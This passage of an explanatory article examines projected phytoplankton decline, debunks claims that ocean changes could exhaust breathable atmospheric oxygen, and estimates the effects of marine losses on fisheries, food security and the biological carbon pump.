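There is more agreement about where phytoplankton will increase or decrease. *Phytoplankton With Flexible Pigment Content Disadvantaged by Projected Future Decrease in Variability* projects that, under high emissions, global biomass will fall by about 4 per cent by the end of the century, with increases at high latitudes and decreases at low ones. Several other models show the same regional pattern, which matches the recent satellite trends.

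The North Atlantic may be an exception among cold seas, because its spring bloom depends on deep winter mixing to bring up nutrients. *The North Atlantic Subpolar Gyre and Phytoplankton Bloom* (2026) notes projections that this mixing will decline abruptly within a few decades, and some models project that the bloom will shrink or collapse this century. That would severely harm the region's fisheries but affect only one part of the ocean.

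The fall in production that Silsbe and colleagues measured over 25 years is already more than twice the average fall that models project by 2100. The models may respond too weakly to warming, the satellite formula may exaggerate the decline, or natural cycles may have contributed to it. If production kept falling by 1.8 billion tonnes per decade, it would be about a quarter lower in 2100 than the 1997–2022 average. This extrapolates the steepest recent estimate, and no model average projects a fall nearly as large. Such a fall would seriously reduce the food available to fish and the carbon that sinks into the deep sea, but about three-quarters of production would remain.

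### The claim that Atlantic plankton had vanished

A much more alarming claim spread in July 2022, when the Scottish newspaper *The Sunday Post* reported that plankton in the Atlantic had been almost wiped out. Its source was the Global Oceanic Environmental Survey (GOES) Foundation, a small organisation led by the marine biologist Howard Dryden. *If 90% of the Atlantic Ocean's Plankton Were Gone, We Would Know About It* (Plower, 2022) describes how environmental groups passed the 90 per cent figure on to thousands of people. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2022) quotes Dryden telling the newspaper that plankton "will be gone in around 25 years".

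Dryden soon told Lead Stories that the newspaper had not let him check the article, and that the 90 per cent figure referred only to the equatorial Atlantic. Other scientists rejected both the headline and his claim. PolitiFact reported that marine biologists and oceanographers had seen no dramatic fall in plankton in the Atlantic or anywhere else. Scientists quoted by EDMO BELUX, a Belgian and Luxembourg fact-checking project, said that a 90 per cent loss would have caused obvious disruption to marine life.

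The sampling could not have supported the claim. For *Near-absence of surface zooplankton and pervasive anthropogenic particles* (Dryden and Duncan, 2026), the crews of eight sailing boats collected half-litre samples of surface water between the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, mostly in January and February 2022. They filtered the water through a mesh of about 20 micrometres and photographed what the mesh caught under a microscope. A computer program then sorted the particles into animals, phytoplankton, plastic and soot.

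The method would have missed most of the phytoplankton. Cells smaller than 20 micrometres account for 84 per cent of production in the western tropical Atlantic, a figure that a reviewer of the 2026 paper cited and the authors accepted. Chlorophyll there also peaks between about 45 and 100 metres down, but the boats sampled only the top metre. Even so, a later check of the images found phytoplankton at 87 per cent of the sampling points.

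A half-litre sample is also too small to show whether animals are scarce. Dryden and Duncan cite a typical density of at least 200 animals per cubic metre in the poorest open water. At that density, a sample would contain an average of one-tenth of an animal, so about nine in ten would contain none even in a normal sea. The samples together should have contained about 25 animals, but Dryden and Duncan now report none. Each of their net tows strained about 44 cubic metres of water and caught only 0.2 to 0.5 animals per cubic metre.

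The surface may therefore have held few animals when the boats crossed. But the figure of 200 is an average for the top 200 metres, and the authors found no earlier measurements of surface animals there, so one crossing cannot show a decline of 90 per cent or any other size.

Dryden and Duncan conceded much of this in reply to the reviewers in August 2026. They wrote that their count of phytoplankton does not measure biomass, chlorophyll or production, and that they had not claimed to have measured a trend. They also withdrew a statement that the surface held a thousandth of the normal number of animals. One reviewer welcomed the changes but said that doubts would remain about what the particles were, because nobody had kept the original samples.

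## Whether the air could run short of oxygen

If phytoplankton kept declining at the steepest recent estimate, the sea would produce about a quarter less oxygen in 2100 than in the early 2000s, but the air would lose far less than 1 per cent of its oxygen. The popular saying that every second breath comes from the ocean implies a much larger loss, about an eighth, because it leaves out the oxygen the sea uses.

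### What "every second breath" counts

The saying comes from estimates of the world's photosynthesis. Field and colleagues calculated in 1998 that plants and phytoplankton turn about 105 billion tonnes of carbon into organic matter each year, a little under half of it at sea. The sea produces about the same share of the oxygen.

These estimates of net primary production do not subtract the oxygen that animals and microbes use when they respire the organic matter. If 0.1 per cent of that matter escapes decay, as Gattuso and colleagues estimate, only 0.005 petamoles remain of the 5 petamoles of oxygen that the sea releases each year. Grégoire and colleagues use a burial rate about three times higher, but on either figure respiration uses up more than 99 per cent of the oxygen.

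Even that surplus may overstate the sea's contribution. Rivers carry organic matter from land into the sea, and its decay uses 0.04 to 0.07 petamoles of oxygen a year. Burial of organic carbon and pyrite in marine sediment releases only 0.021 petamoles a year. Grégoire and colleagues conclude that the ocean now appears to use more oxygen than it produces, although the estimates are too rough to be sure. The sea is still giving off oxygen because warming drives it out of the water, but this reduces the amount dissolved in the sea.

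Gattuso and colleagues want people to stop saying that the ocean provides half of the oxygen we breathe, a claim they found in statements by John Kerry, Emmanuel Macron, UNESCO and the European Commission. They accept that the ocean supplied much of the air's oxygen over geological time, but they think the claim is wrong and misleads the public about why the sea needs protection.

Grégoire and colleagues would keep the saying that every second breath we take comes from the ocean, but make clear who "we" are. The saying is true if "we" means all living things, including fish and plankton. If it means people, they prefer six breaths in seven, the figure based on burial.

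The two groups agree about the chemistry and disagree mainly about which fact to use as a slogan. The weakness of "six in seven" is that land plants buried far more carbon in the coal swamps of about 300 million years ago than they now bury in peat bogs.

Photosynthesis releases about 9 petamoles of oxygen a year, according to Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*. The air holds 37,125 petamoles, so at that rate living things replace its oxygen molecules over roughly 4,000 years. The supply itself is older than the molecules in it, and human survival depends on the size of that supply.

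### How much oxygen the air could lose

A petamole of oxygen weighs 32 gigatonnes (a gigatonne is a billion tonnes), so the air holds about 1.19 million gigatonnes. Dividing a loss by this total gives the share lost. To turn that share into a gain in altitude, one can use the fact that air pressure falls by about 1 per cent for every 84 metres of climbing near sea level:

equivalent climb in metres = −8,400 × ln(1 − share lost)

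For a loss of 3 per cent, this gives −8,400 × ln(0.97), or about 260 metres.

*The global oxygen budget and its future projection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) estimates that burning fossil fuels used 38.2 gigatonnes of oxygen in 2015. It assumes that 1.4 molecules of oxygen are used for each molecule of carbon dioxide released, because the hydrogen in fuel burns as well as the carbon. The same ratio gives about 38 gigatonnes for 2025, when emissions were 10.3 gigatonnes of carbon according to ECO Magazine's *Record Greenhouse Gases, Sea Level, and Ocean Heat*. At this rate, using 1 per cent of the air's oxygen would take about 310 years.

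The supply of fossil fuel limits how much oxygen burning it can remove from the air. In 1970 the geochemist Wallace Broecker calculated that burning all known reserves would use less than 3 per cent of that oxygen. Keeling and colleagues have since estimated that burning the reserves would use up to 0.8 per cent, and that burning all the fossil fuel people might ever extract, an estimated 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon, would use 1.6 per cent.

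If warming drove all the dissolved oxygen out of the sea, that oxygen would enter the air. The sea's loss would reduce the oxygen in the air only if decay used up the dissolved oxygen and the air then replaced it. Estimates of the sea's oxygen range from about 227 to 280 petamoles, so replacing it once would take 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

If phytoplankton stopped producing oxygen, respiration in the sea would also fall, because marine life would soon run out of food. The IPCC's 2013 report estimates that living things in the sea contain about 3 gigatonnes of carbon and dissolved organic matter about 700. At 1.3 molecules of oxygen per atom of carbon, the ratio that Keeling and colleagues use for dissolved matter, oxidising all of it would take about 76 petamoles, or 0.2 per cent of the air's oxygen. Adding the 1,750 gigatonnes of carbon in the upper layer of seabed sediment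 raises the total to about 0.7 per cent. Microbes would take a very long time to use this much oxygen, because most of the material resists decay.

Over longer periods, the air would also lose the oxygen that marine burial now supplies. At 0.021 petamoles a year, this loss would take about 18,000 years to reach 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

Keeling and colleagues estimate that if photosynthesis stopped on land as well as in the ocean, and all the organic matter in vegetation, soil and permafrost then decayed, the air would lose 435 petamoles, or 1.2 per cent, of its oxygen. Forest fires cannot threaten the oxygen supply either, since they can burn only the carbon that vegetation holds.

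| Event | Oxygen used, in gigatonnes | Share of the air's oxygen | Equivalent climb from sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of burning fossil fuel | 38 | 0.003% | 0.3 metres |
| Decay of all living and dissolved organic matter in the sea | 2,400 | 0.2% | 17 metres |
| The same, with upper seabed sediment | 8,500 | 0.7% | 60 metres |
| Refilling a sea that had lost all its oxygen | 7,300–9,000 | 0.6–0.8% | 50–65 metres |
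| Burning all fossil fuel reserves (upper estimate) | 9,900 | 0.8% | 70 metres |
| Decay of all vegetation, soil and permafrost | 13,900 | 1.2% | 100 metres |
| Burning all fossil fuel that may ever be recoverable | 18,600 | 1.6% | 130 metres |
| Broecker's upper limit for fossil fuels | 35,600 | 3% | 260 metres |

Some of these losses overlap, because marine decay would partly use oxygen already in the water. Even without subtracting the overlap, the air would lose only 4.2 per cent of its oxygen if all recoverable fuel were burned, all organic matter on land, in the sea and in its upper sediment decayed, and the sea were then completely refilled with oxygen. People at sea level would breathe as they now do at about 360 metres, which is lower than Madrid.

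### What such a loss would do to people

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is almost full near sea level, so slightly less oxygen in the air hardly changes how much the blood delivers. Keeling and colleagues expect the partial pressure of oxygen at sea level to fall by 1.3 millimetres of mercury by 2300 if emissions stay very high. They estimate that this would lower maximal oxygen uptake, the fastest rate at which a person can use oxygen in hard exercise, by 0.4 per cent at most, and probably by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Passing storms cause similar changes in pressure.

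Some people are more sensitive, but the effects on them would also be small. A drop of 2 millimetres might lower the maximal oxygen uptake of trained athletes by 0.75 per cent and make newborns about 15 grams lighter. Patients with emphysema, a lung disease, die about two years earlier in Colorado towns at 2,100 metres than in those at 1,400 metres. Scaling this difference down to the oxygen loss expected by 2300 gives a few months at most.

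Healthy people lose 10 per cent of their maximal oxygen uptake only when the partial pressure of oxygen falls to about 125 millimetres of mercury, the level at an altitude of 2,000 metres. For sea-level air to reach that pressure, it would have to lose about 21 per cent of its oxygen, nearly 14 times as much as burning all recoverable fossil fuel would use. People could survive even this. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) reports that about 140 million people live above 2,500 metres, though long-term residents face a higher risk of chronic mountain sickness and pregnancy complications.

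People living at the highest altitudes may gain some oxygen as the climate warms, because warm air expands upwards and raises the air pressure on mountains. Above about 3,600 metres, this gain outweighs the loss of oxygen in the high-emissions scenario that Keeling and colleagues use. Capturing carbon dioxide from power stations and storing it underground would remove that benefit, because the fuel would still use up oxygen when burned, but without the warming. If all the emissions in the scenario were stored underground, oxygen pressure would drop by 1.8 millimetres of mercury, about as much as it does in a climb of 90 metres. Keeling and colleagues regard this as a very weak argument against carbon capture.

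### What the measurements show

The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California has measured oxygen in the air since 1989, using samples from stations around the world. The changes are very small, so scientists record the ratio of oxygen to nitrogen, which is a gas that varies much less. *Scripps O2 Global Oxygen Measurements* gives the decline as 19 "per meg" a year, or 19 of every million oxygen molecules in the air. That is about 22 gigatonnes a year, and at this rate the air would take more than 500 years to lose 1 per cent of its oxygen.

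Between 1991 and 2018 the air lost 20 petamoles, or 0.05 per cent, of its oxygen. In a climate model used by Keeling and colleagues, the total loss since before the Industrial Revolution is 48 petamoles, which lowers the available oxygen as much as climbing about 11 metres.

Fuel burning uses more oxygen than the air is losing because land and sea replace some of it. Extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, which stores carbon on land and adds oxygen to the air, and the warming sea releases oxygen. The model that Keeling and colleagues use includes these effects and reproduced the measured decline without being adjusted to fit the oxygen data.

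This agreement is good evidence against a large hidden loss. If all of the 7.4 per cent fall in marine production that Silsbe and colleagues estimated had reduced the air's oxygen supply, the loss would have been about 11 gigatonnes of oxygen a year by 2022, half of the measured decline. The known causes explain too much of the decline for a loss of that size to be likely.

### A model in which plankton and oxygen collapse

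The most widely repeated scientific warning about suffocation comes from Sekerci and Petrovskii, two mathematicians at the University of Leicester, in *Mathematical Modelling of Plankton-Oxygen Dynamics Under the Climate Change* (2015). They conclude that warming could abruptly stop phytoplankton from producing oxygen and kill most life on Earth, and write that "the danger to be stifled is probably more real than to be drowned".

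Their model has three equations, for dissolved oxygen (*c*), phytoplankton (*u*) and zooplankton (*v*), all in scaled units:

d*c*/d*t* = *A* × *u* / (*c* + 1) − *δ* × *u* × *c* / (*c* + *c*₂) − *ν* × *v* × *c* / (*c* + *c*₃) − *c*

d*u*/d*t* = [*B* × *c* / (*c* + *c*₁) − *u*] × *u* − *u* × *v* / (*u* + *h*) − *σ* × *u*

d*v*/d*t* = *η* × [*c*² / (*c*² + *c*₄²)] × *u* × *v* / (*u* + *h*) − *μ* × *v*

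In the first equation, photosynthesis adds oxygen at a rate that depends on *A*, while plankton respiration and chemical reactions remove it. In the second, phytoplankton grow faster when they have more oxygen, which they need at night. They lose cells to crowding, grazing and natural death. In the third, zooplankton turn food into offspring efficiently only when there is enough oxygen. The remaining letters are constants.

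Sekerci and Petrovskii represent warming as a steady change in *A*. They try both an increase and a decrease, because the few available experiments do not show which is more likely. Plankton survive only at intermediate values. With the constants they chose, oxygen and plankton levels are steady until *A* reaches about 2.01, then begin to swing up and down. At about 2.055, the swings become so large that the plankton die out and oxygen falls to zero. If *A* falls too low, the plankton die out without any swings. Because warming in the model never stops, it eventually causes a collapse.

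The result follows from the equations and gives little evidence of how close the real sea might be to such a point. Sekerci and Petrovskii did not estimate the constants from data. They based their suggested danger level of 5 to 6°C of warming, a rough figure, on an earlier paper rather than on the model's output. The threshold also changed greatly when they let currents mix neighbouring patches of water. In one such run, plankton survived until *A* reached about 2.4.

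A more basic problem is that the equations leave out the oxygen that the surface of the real sea constantly takes in from the air. Once the model's water has lost its oxygen, it can never recover.

Including this supply would change the outcome, because plankton could grow back after a crash. According to the second equation, a few surviving cells will multiply if *B* × *c* / (*c* + *c*₁) is greater than *σ*. With the published constants, this happens when the oxygen level *c* is above about 0.04, roughly a tenth of its starting value in the simulations. Surface water in contact with the air would stay well above that.

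Sekerci and Petrovskii then extend the result from the water to the air, which their model does not include. They rely on an estimate that phytoplankton produce about 70 per cent of atmospheric oxygen. They define net production as the oxygen a cell releases by day minus what it respires at night, and assume that this surplus ends up in the air. The definition leaves out the animals and microbes that use nearly all of the surplus. Petrovskii states the assumption in the abstract of a talk, *Complex dynamics, regime shifts, catastrophes and long-term transients*, where he writes that a significant fall in net production is "likely to eventually result in the depletion of atmospheric oxygen". Even if every phytoplankton cell died, the air would lose only the 0.2 to 0.7 per cent calculated above, plus a much slower loss once burial stopped.

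Sekerci and Petrovskii acknowledge that their model simplifies ocean currents, ignores the lower solubility of oxygen in warm water, and depends on experiments with only a handful of species. They say they wanted to identify a possible threat, not to calculate when it would arrive. *A two-timescale model of plankton-oxygen dynamics predicts formation of Oxygen Minimum Zones* (2023), a later study of a similar kind, also predicts global anoxia. Its model covers dissolved oxygen, so the prediction concerns life in the sea and is not evidence that the air would run short.

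### A large number of tonnes

Huang and colleagues reach an equally alarming conclusion from an oxygen budget for the whole atmosphere. They estimate that if emissions stay very high, the air will lose about 100 gigatonnes of oxygen a year by the end of this century, nearly five times the present rate. They warn that life on Earth "will inevitably suffer from hypoxia" if people continue as they are.

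Their own figures do not support the warning. Under very high emissions, the oxygen content of the air falls from 20.946 to 20.825 per cent by 2100. This is a relative loss of 0.6 per cent, equivalent to climbing about 50 metres. Under moderate emissions it falls to 20.89 per cent, equivalent to climbing about 22 metres. A loss of 100 gigatonnes a year could become dangerous only if it continued for well over a thousand years, but burning fossil fuel fast enough to cause that loss would use up all recoverable fuel in less than 200 years.

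The budget also gives too much weight to breathing. Between 1990 and 2005, people used about 3.1 gigatonnes of oxygen a year and livestock 2.2, while burning fossil fuels used 25. Huang and colleagues expect population growth to add to the decline. But plants release about as much oxygen when they make food as people and animals use when they respire it. Population growth can affect the air's oxygen through fuel use and forest clearance, but hardly at all through breathing.

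### A parabola extended for thousands of years

To show what is at stake for humanity, Huang and colleagues cite a paper by Martin, McKenna and Livina, which uses a curve that Livina and two other researchers fitted to the Scripps measurements in 2015. A straight line through the data would reach zero oxygen in about 50,000 years. The researchers instead fitted a parabola, on which the decline keeps accelerating and the air runs out of oxygen in about 4,400 years. Martin and colleagues predict that people could survive without protection for only about 3,600 years.

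The measured decline sped up over those decades because people were burning more fuel each year. The parabola extends this acceleration for thousands of years from about 25 years of data. The curve starts at the present rate of decline and reaches zero oxygen in 4,400 years. After 3,600 years, it would leave the air with about a third of its oxygen, roughly what a climber has on the summit of Everest. By then, the air would have lost some 800,000 gigatonnes, more than 40 times as much as burning all recoverable fossil fuel would use, and would be losing about 400 gigatonnes more each year.

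No known process could use oxygen on that scale. Sedimentary rocks contain enough organic carbon to do so, but almost all of it is spread too thinly to be worth extracting. Keeling and colleagues therefore reject the curve as having no geochemical basis, and say it amounts to projecting recent trends in fuel use without allowing for the fuel to run out. Martin and colleagues themselves call the projection highly uncertain. Their date for the end of human survival depends on the curve, though their account of how bodies adapt to thin air does not.

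### What controls oxygen over millions of years

Over geological time, the burial of organic carbon adds oxygen to the air, while reactions with exposed rock and volcanic gases remove it. Burning fossil fuel exposes old carbon to the air at least a hundred times faster than natural processes do. Once the burning stopped, replacing the oxygen used by 5,000 gigatonnes of carbon would take about 24,000 years at the recent rate of burial, even if natural losses stopped completely.

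Several processes keep the amount of oxygen in the air from drifting too far. Grégoire and colleagues explain that exposed organic matter reacts more slowly when the air contains less oxygen, so less oxygen is lost. The phosphorus loop that spreads anoxia also helps, because it sends more organic carbon to the seabed for burial.

The feedback loop that could strip oxygen from much of the sea would therefore probably add oxygen to the air. If an oceanic anoxic event doubled the burial of organic carbon at sea for 100,000 years, it would add about 1,600 petamoles of oxygen, or 4 per cent of the present amount, before any extra losses through weathering or fire. People on land would probably still have plenty of oxygen to breathe during such an event.

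These controls have not held oxygen constant. According to Keeling and colleagues, it has ranged from about 60 to 140 per cent of the present level while mammals and other animals evolved, but significant changes took millions of years. Ozaki and Reinhard estimate that oxygen in the air will fall below 1 per cent of its present level in 1.08 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.14 billion.

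They used a model that links the cycles of carbon, oxygen, phosphorus, sulphur and methane with the climate and with the exchange of material between the Earth's crust and mantle. They ran it about 400,000 times from 600 million years ago to the present, each time with different values for uncertain quantities such as volcanic activity and erosion. They kept the 4,787 runs that ended with roughly today's air, temperature and seawater, and continued them into the future.

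In these runs, the Sun's slow brightening causes the decline. A hotter climate speeds up weathering, which removes carbon dioxide from the air until plants no longer have enough for photosynthesis. Oxygen then falls and methane rises. When Ozaki and Reinhard kept the Sun's brightness constant, the long-term decline disappeared. Removing land plants from the model moved the date only slightly, to 1.04 billion years from now.

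Oxygen drops below 10 per cent of its present level after about 1.05 billion years and below 1 per cent some 30 million years later, a quick fall by geological standards. People could not breathe air with a tenth of today's oxygen, so the air would become unbreathable somewhat before the first date.

Ozaki and Reinhard point to several processes that could shift the timing. Some chemical reactions in marine mud return carbon dioxide to the air, which might keep plants supplied for longer but would also make the climate hotter. A haze of organic particles, formed as methane builds up, could cool the planet and slow the loss of oxygen. Farming may end long before the air loses its oxygen, because some models suggest that in less than 500 million years carbon dioxide could be too scarce for most kinds of land plants, including wheat and rice, to grow.

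## Effects on food supply and climate

The air would stay breathable even if every living thing in the sea died, so a decline in marine life could harm people far inland mainly through food or the climate. Food is the nearer concern, because effects on the climate would take much longer to build up. Current models project that the sea will support about 7 per cent fewer fish by the end of this century if emissions fall quickly, and about 21 per cent fewer if they stay very high.

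### How a small loss of plankton becomes a larger loss of fish

Small drifting animals eat phytoplankton, small fish eat those animals, and larger fish eat the small fish. Each step passes on only about a tenth of the energy, because animals burn most of their food to stay alive. Sea animals burn more in warmer water, so less energy reaches the next step.

Suppose that phytoplankton production falls by 3 per cent, the average that recent climate models project for very high emissions, and that each of the three steps passes on 9.5 per cent of the energy instead of 10. The share of today's food that still reaches the larger fish is then:

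0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.83

In this example, a 3 per cent loss at the bottom of the food chain becomes a 17 per cent loss at the top. *Global ensemble projections reveal trophic amplification of ocean biomass declines* (Lotze, Tittensor and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in six models of marine ecosystems. In these models, the total mass of animals fell by an average of 5 per cent for each degree of warming, and predators lost the most.

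Oxygen loss also shrinks the space in which fish can live. *Ocean Oxygen Loss*, a briefing by Meissner, Barley and Forrest for the Australian charity Minderoo Foundation, reports that in some places blue marlin lost about a metre of their depth range each year, or 15 per cent between 1960 and 2010. It also cites a forecast that anchovies off Peru and California will lose half of their habitat by the end of the century. Fish crowded near the surface are easier to catch, so catches may hold up while a stock declines, and managers may think the stock is recovering.

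### What the fisheries models project

*Climate change risks to marine ecosystems and fisheries* (Blanchard and Novaglio, 2024), a report for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), gives the most detailed projections by country. It uses results from FishMIP, a network of researchers who run the same climate scenarios through different ecosystem models. The main measure is the mass of sea animals weighing between 10 grams and 100 kilograms, mostly fish. The table shows the average change since 2005–2014 for the world and for the seven countries with the largest catches, which together land almost half of the world's marine catch. The low-emissions path keeps global warming below 2°C in 2100, and the high-emissions path leads to more than 4°C.

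| Waters | 2041–2050, low emissions | 2041–2050, high emissions | 2091–2100, low emissions | 2091–2100, high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | −5% | −7% | −7% | −21% |
| China | −12% | −11% | −9% | −31% |
| India | −7% | −9% | −9% | −20% |
| Indonesia | −9% | −12% | −9% | −25% |
| Peru | −6% | −10% | −8% | −37% |
| Russia | −2% | −4% | −5% | −20% |
| United States | −8% | −11% | −10% | −29% |
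| Viet Nam | −10% | −12% | −8% | −23% |

The level of emissions makes little difference to projected fish losses before 2050 but a large difference by the 2090s. On the high-emissions path, 48 countries and territories lose more than 30 per cent of their fish by then. On the low-emissions path, the losses in Palau, Tuvalu, Nauru, Micronesia and Solomon Islands are 68 to 90 per cent smaller.

Every model run projects a global decline in fish, but its size is less certain. Under high emissions, the standard deviation between runs in the 2090s is 6 percentage points for the world and 20 for Peru. The models project gains in a few places, mainly in the Arctic, but their results there often differ on whether fish will increase at all.

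The projections leave out fishing, so they describe how many fish the sea could support rather than the size of future catches. If the largest sustainable catch shrinks in proportion, a 21 per cent loss of fish would cut today's catch of 80 million tonnes by about 17 million tonnes. The actual change would also depend on how well governments manage fishing.

These figures barely account for oxygen loss. Only two of the nine FishMIP models use dissolved oxygen as an input, and only one of those two is among the six models used for the table. The other one covers 956 commercially fished species and also accounts for acidity. *Climate change drives shifts in straddling fish stocks in the world's ocean* uses it to project how stocks will move between national waters and the high seas. The losses projected in the table therefore come mostly from warming and changes in plankton, and oxygen loss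 would probably make them larger.

Observations do not suggest that the models exaggerate. ClimateChangePost reports that Chaikin and colleagues (2026) found a 7 per cent fall in fish biomass for every 0.1°C per decade of seabed warming. This figure depends on the speed of warming, so it can't be compared directly with the models' 5 per cent per degree. Responses also vary widely between stocks and between regions, according to *Global Marine Fishery Stock Productivity Under Climate Change* (Ma, Huse and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructed the past productivity of 710 stocks.

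Even in a badly affected region, the projected losses are much smaller than a collapse. Off Somalia, monsoon winds draw up nutrients that feed one of the Indian Ocean's richest fishing grounds. *The future fate of Somali upwelling productivity and the implications for fisheries* projects that, with high emissions, nitrogen in the core of this area in July will fall by 47 per cent by the 2090s and phytoplankton production by 26 per cent. The region would have about 20 per cent less fish by 2100.

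### How much of the world's food comes from the sea

FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026) reports that global production of fish and other aquatic animals reached a record 195 million tonnes in 2024. Farms produced 103 million tonnes of this, marine fisheries 80 million and inland fisheries 12 million. People ate about 89 per cent of the total, and most of the rest became fishmeal and fish oil.

Fish probably supplies a little over 1 per cent of the world's food energy. Pressenza, a news agency, reported an average of 33 kilocalories per person per day, based on 2010 data. People now have about 21 kilograms of aquatic food a year each, up from 19 in 2010, so the average today is probably about 37 kilocalories a day, out of a total food supply of about 3,000.

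Aquatic foods supply a larger share of protein. They provide 15 per cent of the world's animal protein, according to remarks by FAO's director-general reported in THISDAY's *Generated by 230 Economic Territories, Global Fisheries, Aquaculture Production Trade Hits $184bn* (2026). *Food systems*, a chapter of the United Nations' World Ocean Assessment, gives about 20 per cent of animal protein and 6.7 per cent of all protein. The 15 per cent figure fits better with the 6.7 per cent, because animal foods supply roughly 40 per cent of the world's protein, and 15 per cent of that is 6 per cent of the total.

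Some countries depend on fish far more than these averages suggest. Fish supplies more than half of the animal protein in many coastal and island nations (UN News, 2026). Blanchard and Novaglio name Solomon Islands, Micronesia, Nauru, Palau and Portugal among the countries that rely heavily on it. Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ghana, Indonesia and Sierra Leone are also among the most dependent, although much of the fish in Bangladesh and Cambodia comes from rivers, lakes and ponds. The Maldives consumes the most fish per person, at 87 kilograms a year (Lanka Business Online, *Asia drives global aquatic production to record high, powered by aquaculture expansion*). Africans eat less fish than people on any other continent, but it supplies 19 per cent of their animal protein and up to 54 per cent in some countries (AgriFocus Africa, *Africa’s Growing Demand for Aquatic Foods Creates a Supply Gap*,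 2026).

### If the whole marine catch disappeared

No projection comes close to a total loss of marine fisheries, but the effect of a total loss is an upper limit on the harm from smaller ones. Fishing boats land 80 million tonnes from the sea, of which about 20 million become fishmeal and oil or go to other non-food uses. People eat the other 60 million, about 35 per cent of all aquatic food. If this share contains the same energy and protein per tonne as the rest, the losses are as follows.

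| Loss | Share of the world's calories | Share of its animal protein | Share of all protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the marine catch | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| The whole marine catch | 0.4% | 5% | 2% |
| All aquatic food, including farmed and freshwater fish | 1.2% | 15% | 6–7% |

Losing the whole marine catch would remove about 13 kilocalories and 2 grams of protein a day from the average diet. For the world's 8.2 billion people, that is about 6 million tonnes of protein a year. Soybeans are about 36 per cent protein, so 17 million tonnes would replace the lost protein and supply more than the missing calories. Replacing the fishmeal as well would take roughly 8 million tonnes more. The total of 25 million tonnes is about 6 per cent of the present soybean harvest, and growing it would take around 9 million hectares, or 0.6 per cent of the world's cropland.

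The poor anchoveta catch of 2023 gives some evidence of how the world copes with a sudden shortage. Anchoveta, the small Peruvian anchovy, supplies much of the world's fishmeal. The catch fell to 2.4 million tonnes in 2023, less than half of the 5 million tonnes caught in 2024, but global aquatic food supply in 2023 still reached 171 million tonnes. The loss was only about 3 per cent of the marine catch and was limited to one place, so it is weak evidence of how people would cope with a loss thirty times larger.

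Fish farming could replace part of the loss. FAO expects total production of aquatic animals to reach 214 million tonnes by 2034, an increase of 19 million in ten years, mostly from farms. The increase is slightly more than the 17 million tonnes that marine fisheries could lose by the 2090s on the high-emissions path. But farms also depend on the sea for feed, and the OECD projects that by 2035 they will use 85 per cent of the world's fishmeal and 54 per cent of its fish oil. Carp and tilapia can grow on plant-based feed, but switching to it would be harder and more expensive for salmon and shrimp farmers. Low oxygen and heat can also kill farmed fish in coastal cages.

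Soybeans would not replace everything that fish provides. Fish is also a source of omega-3 fats, iron, zinc and vitamins A and B12, which poor families often can't get from other foods they can afford. The calculation therefore rules out a worldwide shortage of calories, but not widespread malnutrition.

### Why the hunger would be regional

A global surplus of soybeans would not help people who could not buy them. The five fish-dependent countries, which include Bangladesh and Sierra Leone, have more than 500 million people in total. Most people there get their calories from rice, maize or cassava, so a loss of fish would mainly cause deficiencies of protein, vitamins and minerals. These deficiencies stunt children's growth and make infections and childbirth more dangerous. Fishing families would lose income as well as food, so some would also lack calories.

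The places that depend most on aquatic food often have the least money to replace it. The OECD expects the supply of aquatic food in Africa to fall from 9.5 to 9.0 kilograms per person by 2035, mainly because the population is growing faster than production. The decline will be steepest south of the Sahara, where hunger is already common. Worldwide, about 645 million people went hungry in 2025, according to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*.

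Wealthier countries could also lose much of their fish, but they would have other options. Fish supplies more than 150 kilocalories per person per day in Iceland and Japan, according to The Fish Site, an aquaculture news service. That is about 5 per cent of a typical diet, and both countries can afford to import a substitute.

A total loss of seafood would cause severe harm in dozens of countries, and could kill many people if aid failed. A global catastrophe on the scale Kemp and colleagues describe, with about two billion deaths, would also require something to go wrong with the food supply on land.

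### The biological carbon pump

Microbes in the deep sea break down sinking cells and droppings, turning most of their carbon back into carbon dioxide. It stays in the deep water until currents return it to the surface, often centuries later. This process, called the biological carbon pump, carries roughly 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year out of the sunlit layer, with estimates ranging from about 5 to 12 billion. Rising water returns nearly all of this carbon to the surface, so comparing the pump with fossil fuel emissions, which are about as large, can be misleading.

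If the biological pump stopped, deep water would keep bringing carbon up, but the pump would no longer carry it down. Carbon dioxide would escape from the sea into the air until the two were in balance again. Most model estimates put the eventual rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide at around 150 to 200 parts per million, and it would take several centuries. This would add 320 to 420 billion tonnes of carbon to the air, as much as fossil fuels now emit in 31 to 41 years. Fossil fuel emissions would take roughly twice that long to raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by the same amount, because land and sea absorb about half of them.

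The warming can be estimated from the usual figure of 3°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide:

warming = 3 × log₂(final level / starting level)

If atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by 150 to 200 parts per million from today's level of about 430, the planet would warm by 1.3 to 1.7°C. The warming could be greater, because most of the estimates describe the ocean before industrialisation, and seawater that has already absorbed fossil carbon is less able to hold more.

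The biological carbon pump would stop only if nearly all phytoplankton died, which no projection includes. If production kept falling at the steepest rate estimated from satellite data, it would be a quarter lower by 2100. If the pump weakened in proportion, atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually rise by about 40 to 50 parts per million, adding 0.4 to 0.5°C of warming over several centuries.

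Even this is probably too high, because the weaker mixing that leaves phytoplankton short of nutrients also brings less carbon up from the deep sea. In climate models, less carbon tends to sink as the ocean warms, but what does sink stays in the deep sea longer, and the two effects roughly offset each other this century.

Oxygen loss could weaken the biological pump through denitrification or strengthen it by releasing phosphorus from the seabed. Meissner and colleagues call the overall effect on carbon storage poorly understood. They note that the ocean absorbs about 30 per cent of human carbon dioxide emissions. Most of this uptake is chemical, with more carbon dioxide dissolving in surface water as the amount in the air rises, so it would continue even if the pump weakened.

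### Nitrous oxide and methane

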